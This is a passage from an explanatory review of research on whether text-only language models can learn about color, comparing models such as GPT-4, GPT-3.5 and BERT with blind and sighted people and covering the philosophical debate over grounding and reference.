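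Blind and sighted participants both gave more colors to artifacts that benefit from them. A separate group had rated how much having many colors helps each artifact do its job, and these ratings correlated with the blind participants' estimates at 0.82. But they correlated just as well with the estimates of sighted participants, who could have remembered what the artifacts look like. The participants' explanations are better evidence of inference. One sighted person said that the fairy tale books at home were colorful, while a blind person said that such books are for children and that colors catch a child's attention. Some blind participants may still have heard that children's books are colorful. They could not have heard about the colors of the objects in the earlier island experiment, because those objects were invented.

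GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.5 with those of both the blind and the sighted group. It also gave more colors to the things that benefit from them, by about the same margin as people did. A finer test compares judgments of how much more colorful one item in a pair is than the other. On this test, GPT-4's answers correlated with the blind group's at 0.6 but with the sighted group's at only 0.23, which could be chance. With only 30 pairs, this difference is weak evidence that GPT-4 resembles blind people because both learned from language. Some of GPT-4's answers were also unlike either group's. Its estimate for scrapbooking tape was 4.75 standard deviations above its own average, while the blind group's was 0.5 above and the sighted group's 0.57 below.

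Hauptman and her co-authors leave open whether GPT-4 has anything like an intuitive theory, an everyday causal understanding of why things look as they do, or instead draws on a vast memory of text. Its explanations don't show which is true. For example, when asked about instruction manuals, it wrote that most of those it had "seen" had a base color, an accent color and black text, which sounds like a sighted person's answer.

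### Was GPT-4 trained only on text?

Hauptman's team describe the version of GPT-4 they tested, gpt-4-0613, as trained exclusively on text, but this is doubtful. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, describes the two models' training process as the same and lists text and image data from the internet among the training material. The card doesn't mention gpt-4-0613, so it doesn't prove that this version learned from images, but a model that accepts only text can still have been trained on images. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, which found that GPT-4's ratings of how well colors go with concepts correlate strongly with people's, classifies GPT-4 as a language-vision model.

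The correlation of 0.5 therefore cannot show how much a model learns about color from text alone. The same doubt applies to other studies that use GPT-4. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models how similar colors, sounds and other stimuli are, and treated the results as a lower bound on what language contains about perception. The results would not be a lower bound if a model had also learned from images, because some of its knowledge could have come from them. Liu's main result doesn't have this problem, because the fiction-trained embeddings learned only from text.

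Training on images doesn't always help, though. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) compared vision-language models with matching text-only models on a task about sensory contrasts between words. The vision-language models did about as well or worse, and BERT, a text-only model from 2018, did best overall with 72%.

### Tests of text-only models

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou et al., 2021) is an early test of models that had seen only text. Using data in which 51 people had named each of 330 color chips, the researchers compared three similar models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with CIELAB, a color space in which the distance between two colors corresponds to how different they look to people.

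One test compared the pattern of similarities among the 18 most common color terms in the models with the pattern in CIELAB. With the color terms in matched sentences, BERT's best layer (one of the successive stages in which a model processes text) reached a rank correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the other test, the researchers fitted a simple linear function to predict a chip's place in CIELAB from the model's representations of its names. They subtracted the score the same method got with the chips shuffled, which left 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA.

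Much simpler methods did nearly as well. Word embeddings reached 0.23 on the first test and 0.72 on the second, and plain co-occurrence statistics scored between 0.70 and 0.72 on the second. The paper concludes that large models capture color space much better, but most of what they capture on these tests seems to be available from co-occurrence. The linear function also has to be trained on real color data, so its success shows that the models contain usable information about how colors are arranged but doesn't show that they can match words to colors by themselves.

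In *Mapping language models to grounded conceptual spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether language models could match color words to numerical color codes after seeing a few examples. Smaller models struggled, but the largest, GPT-3, could extend the pairing to some colors not in the examples. This suggests that once a few color words are connected to something outside ordinary language, the relations between color words can help a model connect the rest. But the codes were still text, so the experiment didn't connect any word to a color that someone sees.

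More recent studies have examined the internal representations of newer models. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) gave four open-weight models color codes such as #9B081A, a dark red, and mapped the models' representations with multidimensional scaling, the method Marmor had used. The colors formed a circle in the early-middle or middle layers, but the circle mostly faded in later layers. However, each code specifies how much red, green and blue the color contains, so the prompts already included part of the information needed to arrange the colors.

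Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, avoided this by using people's own descriptions of colors, such as "dark green", in several languages. The arrangements of colors in five text-only models matched CIELAB only weakly, scoring between 0 and 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. The match was best in the early or middle layers. The arrangements matched each other better across languages, scoring between 0.15 and 0.7. Loyola and his co-authors conclude that the models learn how languages organize color more than how people perceive it.

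Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal representations could still identify colors with 96.7% accuracy. This is consistent with the weak match with CIELAB, because a classifier can use just the information that helps it sort colors, while the comparison with CIELAB reflects everything the models represent about a description. A description such as "garden's darkest night", from the same study, conveys much more than color. Many of the others contain an ordinary color word, which may also have made them easier to classify.

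## Whether the evidence about blind people carries over to language models

The strong version of the argument from blindness assumes that a model can get from text whatever blind people get from language. But blind people have other senses and a human brain, and they learn language by talking with people. If their knowledge of color depends on these advantages, that knowledge is weaker evidence of what a model could learn from text.

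### Other senses

Unlike a blind person, who lacks only sight, a text-only model has no senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* that people without sight can still draw on touch and bodily sensations, which provide some of the same information that others get by seeing. For example, a blind person can feel that a black car gets hotter in the sun than a white one.

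Touch seems to matter more in blind people's concepts than in sighted people's. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Laura Speed and four co-authors asked 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers how strongly people experience each of 100 things through different senses. The blind participants gave higher ratings for touch to food, musical instruments and every other kind of thing except animals.

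However, *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, notes that nobody can touch, smell or taste a color, so blind people can learn about color only through communication. They might still link colors to other senses in private ways, as in Locke's story of a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* considers this possibility and cites a brain-imaging study that makes it less likely. When sighted people compared color words, activity in their visual cortex reflected how similar the colors were. In blind people, activity in language-related regions reflected this similarity instead. This evidence is indirect, since those regions may do more than process language.

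Touch and hearing probably don't teach blind people that orange lies between red and yellow. But these senses do teach them what blood, fire and ripe fruit are like, and color words get some of their meaning from their connections to such things. Word embeddings can capture the association between blue and "cold" from text alone, so a learner doesn't need to feel cold to pick it up. But a blind person also knows what cold is, and whether a text-only model can know this is part of the debate.

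### Causal reasoning

Blind people could predict whether invented objects would share a color, so they can both remember facts about color and reason about it. If this reasoning requires a human brain, or experience of making and using things, a model might learn much less from the same language.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) gives a reason to think that models could learn to make inferences. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still infer from "this is an elm" that it is a tree. Such inferences connect words to other words, and language models learn these connections. Causal explanations are also common in text. For example, a model could read many times that stop signs are red so that drivers notice them.

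But a model can repeat an explanation it has read without being able to apply it to a new case. Hauptman and colleagues could not tell which GPT-4 was doing, and GPT-4 may have learned from images anyway. A better test would be to ask a text-only model about objects invented for the test, since the published examples may be in its training data. If the model answered as people do, that would be good evidence that text can teach this kind of reasoning. If it failed, a better model might still learn more from the same text.

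### Conversation and the amount of language

Marmor's early-blind students said they had learned about colors mostly by talking with people. In a conversation, a blind person can ask whether a shirt matches a pair of trousers, and other people can correct their mistakes. They also know what is going on around them while people talk. Landau and Gleitman argued that children need this knowledge of the situation as well as the form of the sentences, but a text-only model gets only the sentences.

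Models get some correction when developers tune them on people's ratings of their answers, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this could bring in knowledge from outside language. For example, a rater who has seen bananas will prefer an answer that calls them yellow. Xu's team think this makes little difference to their results, because the training method penalizes a model for moving too far from what it learned by predicting text. They say they can't measure the effect, since the companies don't publish enough about how they trained the models.

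Models also learn from far more language than any person does. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a human would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3. They conclude that text alone might eventually yield knowledge that people get through their senses, but only very inefficiently. So a model might make up for the lack of conversation by reading more. But if blind people need so much less language, something else is probably helping them learn, which makes their knowledge of color weaker evidence for what language alone can teach.

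### Borrowing reference from other speakers

When a blind person says "red", the word refers to red things, even though the speaker can't see which things are red. One explanation is that blind people belong to a language community that includes people who can see. A skeptic could say that a model belongs to no such community, so its words refer to nothing.

Mandelkern and Linzen, a philosopher and a linguist, argue that a model's words may refer in the same way. If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the trail wouldn't be about anyone. But if Luke, who is taking a logic class, reads that sentence in a short article and texts it to a friend, he says something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this. The only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead,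 so Luke's beliefs can't be what makes the name refer to Peano. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the name refers to Peano because Luke got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

This view is called externalism because it holds that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's mind. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed it in the 1970s. In one of Putnam's examples, many people can't tell elms from beeches, but if they point to an elm and call it a beech, they have said something false. Their word "beech" still refers to beeches, partly because they defer to people who know about trees. Blind people could likewise refer to red things by deferring to people who can see them.

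The people who wrote a model's training text used "Peano" to refer to Peano and "red" to refer to red things. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history of use could be enough to make the model's words refer too, even if the model can't know about it. They imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to write "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", most people would probably accept that he was referring to Peano.

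Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that models' words refer. The main open question is whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense. This may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do, and the philosopher Gary Ostertag, among others, doubts that models have one. Izzy's case doesn't settle this, since he is human and presumably has intentions. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also defend an externalist view of AI in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), but they think existing versions of externalism are too closely modeled on humans to apply to AI unchanged.

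Even if the argument succeeds, it shows little about understanding. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. Locke's blind speaker, who thinks yellow is a texture, might likewise refer to yellow, unless reference requires knowing at least that yellow is a color. The argument also doesn't refute Bender and Koller's octopus test, which was about whether a system can learn the connection between words and things, because a word can have that connection even if the system hasn't learned it.

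### Relating colors and picking them out

Neither a blind person nor a text-only model could pick out red things by sight. To explain what her early-blind students lacked, Marmor used a list of five things that knowing a word's meaning lets people do, from the psychologists George Miller and Philip Johnson-Laird:

1. relate the word to others of the same kind
2. bring to mind what they remember about it
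3. use it correctly in a sentence
4. say what the thing is for
5. tell what the word applies to and what it doesn't

Marmor's experiment showed that early-blind people can do the first for color words, and she saw little reason to expect them to have trouble with the next three. But she expected them to fail at the last, because if they gained sight, they would not be able to point to the things that color words refer to.

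The color circle shows why the first doesn't lead to the last. Suppose that $x_i$ is the position of color *i* on a map of similarities, and that *R* rotates the whole map. The rotation changes none of the distances:

$$\lVert R x_i - R x_j \rVert = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

If colors were evenly spaced around the color circle, a person could shift every name to the next color and still make all the same similarity judgments. Real colors are unevenly spaced, which rules out some wrong pairings of names and colors, but a learner who knew only the distances between names couldn't use the unevenness without knowing what the colors looked like. Those distances become much more useful once someone has pointed out a few colors, as Patel and Pavlick's experiment with GPT-3 suggests.

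Blind people are a counterexample to the claim that nobody can know any of a color word's meaning without seeing the color. Someone could still insist that knowing what "red" means requires being able to recognize red things, but they would then have to say that blind people don't fully know what the word means.

The counterexample doesn't show that text is enough. That would take a learner who had only text, and blind people have much more.

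### Similar answers from different brains

People can also give similar answers for different reasons. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (Wang, Men and colleagues, 2020) compared how sighted people and people blind from birth or early life store knowledge of object colors in the brain. According to a summary of the findings in *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind* (Lu, Wang and Bi, 2023), sighted people represented this knowledge in both the posterior fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, and the dorsal anterior temporal lobe, near the front of the brain's side. Blind people had only the temporal lobe representation, since the one in the fusiform gyrus depends on having seen colors.

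If two groups of humans can store the same facts in different ways, a model that gives humanlike answers could work differently from both groups. This is a reason not to read too much into the model's answers.

But the result also helps the other side, because sighted people also have the representation that doesn't depend on sight. *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain*, a review of this research, proposes that the brain stores knowledge in two forms, one derived from the senses and the other from language. On this view, blind people have the part of sighted people's color knowledge that comes from language, and a model might have something similar.

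An earlier experiment supports this. *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind* (Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues, 2018) compared brain activity for words such as "red" and "rainbow" with activity for "justice", "cup" and "rain". According to BPS Research Digest's *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (2019), the 14 sighted participants represented "red" and "justice" in different brain regions, but the 12 blind participants represented both in the same region. Alfonso Caramazza, the senior author, concluded that blind people know what "red" means the way everyone knows what "justice" means.

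Almost everyone would agree that people can understand "justice" without seeing it, but they learn about it partly by being treated fairly and unfairly, which a model never is. Brain scans show more clearly where the brain stores knowledge than how it uses it. Knowledge from the senses and knowledge from language may not be entirely separate, since *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection* argues that even the visual cortex needs a link to the language system to represent knowledge about objects.

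### What experience adds

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* lists the philosopher Frank Jackson alongside Locke as someone who doubted that blind people could acquire coherent knowledge of color. But Jackson's 1982 thought experiment makes a different point. Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, knows every physical fact about color vision. Jackson argued that when she first saw red, she would still learn what it is like to see it. Mary already knows a great deal about color before then, so a person or a model could lack the experience and still have much of the knowledge. Researchers need to test whether experience also improves that knowledge.

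*Statistical or Embodied?*, a 2025 study by Ethan Nadler, Douglas Guilbeault, Lisa Aziz-Zadeh and others, tested this with color metaphors. Savchuk (2025), in *Blood Is Red, Math Is Blue*, reports that the researchers recruited more than 500 men with normal color vision and more than 150 color-blind men. For each word, participants chose the best and worst match from a dozen colors. Some words were emotions, numbers or academic subjects, and others were made up, such as "gricker". The researchers also gave each question more than 100 times to GPT-3.5, an earlier model behind ChatGPT.

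For each word, about 20% to 40% of the people in each group chose the same color, compared with the 8% expected by chance. GPT-3.5's choices were also consistent, but they differed from people's. Both people and the model most often chose blue for "math", but people chose gray for "gricker" while GPT-3.5 overwhelmingly chose green. For the opposite of "math", people most often chose pink and GPT-3.5 most often chose purple. Overall, color-blind people's choices were closer to those of people with normal vision than to the model's.

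The researchers also asked people, including professional painters, to explain color metaphors. McNulty (2025) reports in *Can ChatGPT actually "see" red?* that painters were noticeably better at interpreting new ones, such as "it was a very pink party". ChatGPT explained that metaphor through pink's association with happiness and love, but had more trouble with "the meeting made him burgundy". It also referred to bodily or sensory experience less often than people did.

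In AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), Guilbeault argues that if color-blind people relied only on word statistics, their answers should have been more like the model's. That seems right, but it doesn't show that seeing colors made the difference, because most color-blind people see some colors and also have emotions and hear how words sound. Guilbeault notes that people tend to match "kiki" to a spiky shape and a rounder-sounding word to a round one, and color-blind people can do this as well as anyone. Including congenitally blind participants would have helped separate these explanations. The painters' results are also open to interpretation, since painters talk and think about color more than most people, as well as looking at it more.

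Xu and colleagues tested a much wider range of words. They asked four models to rate about 4,400 English words on scales that people had already used. Some scales measured qualities such as how exciting or large something is, without directly involving the senses. Others measured how much people experience something through each of six senses, or through actions with each of five parts of the body. The researchers then compared each model's agreement with individual people to people's agreement with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

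| Model | Trained on images? | Non-sensory scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Action scales (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models fell short of people on every sensory scale. For vision, GPT-3.5's agreement with people was 1.44 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, PaLM's was 2.10 below, and GPT-4's was slightly above. GPT-4's largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were on the scales most closely related to vision, which suggests that learning from images helped. But the two models probably differed in other ways, and Gemini, which had also learned from images, did little better than PaLM by the standard in the table.

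Blind people did better than GPT-3.5 and PaLM on a similar task. Speed's early-blind participants rated how strongly people experience things by sight, and their ratings didn't differ from those of sighted people. They seem to have learned something about sight that the two models didn't learn from far more text. The comparison is rough because Speed's study was small and in Dutch, and a few of the blind participants had lost their sight after their first year. GPT-3.5 and PaLM are also old models. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, a newer model that accepts only text, performed about as well as GPT-4. If DeepSeek-V3 was also trained only on text, then models can learn more about the senses from text than the older ones did.
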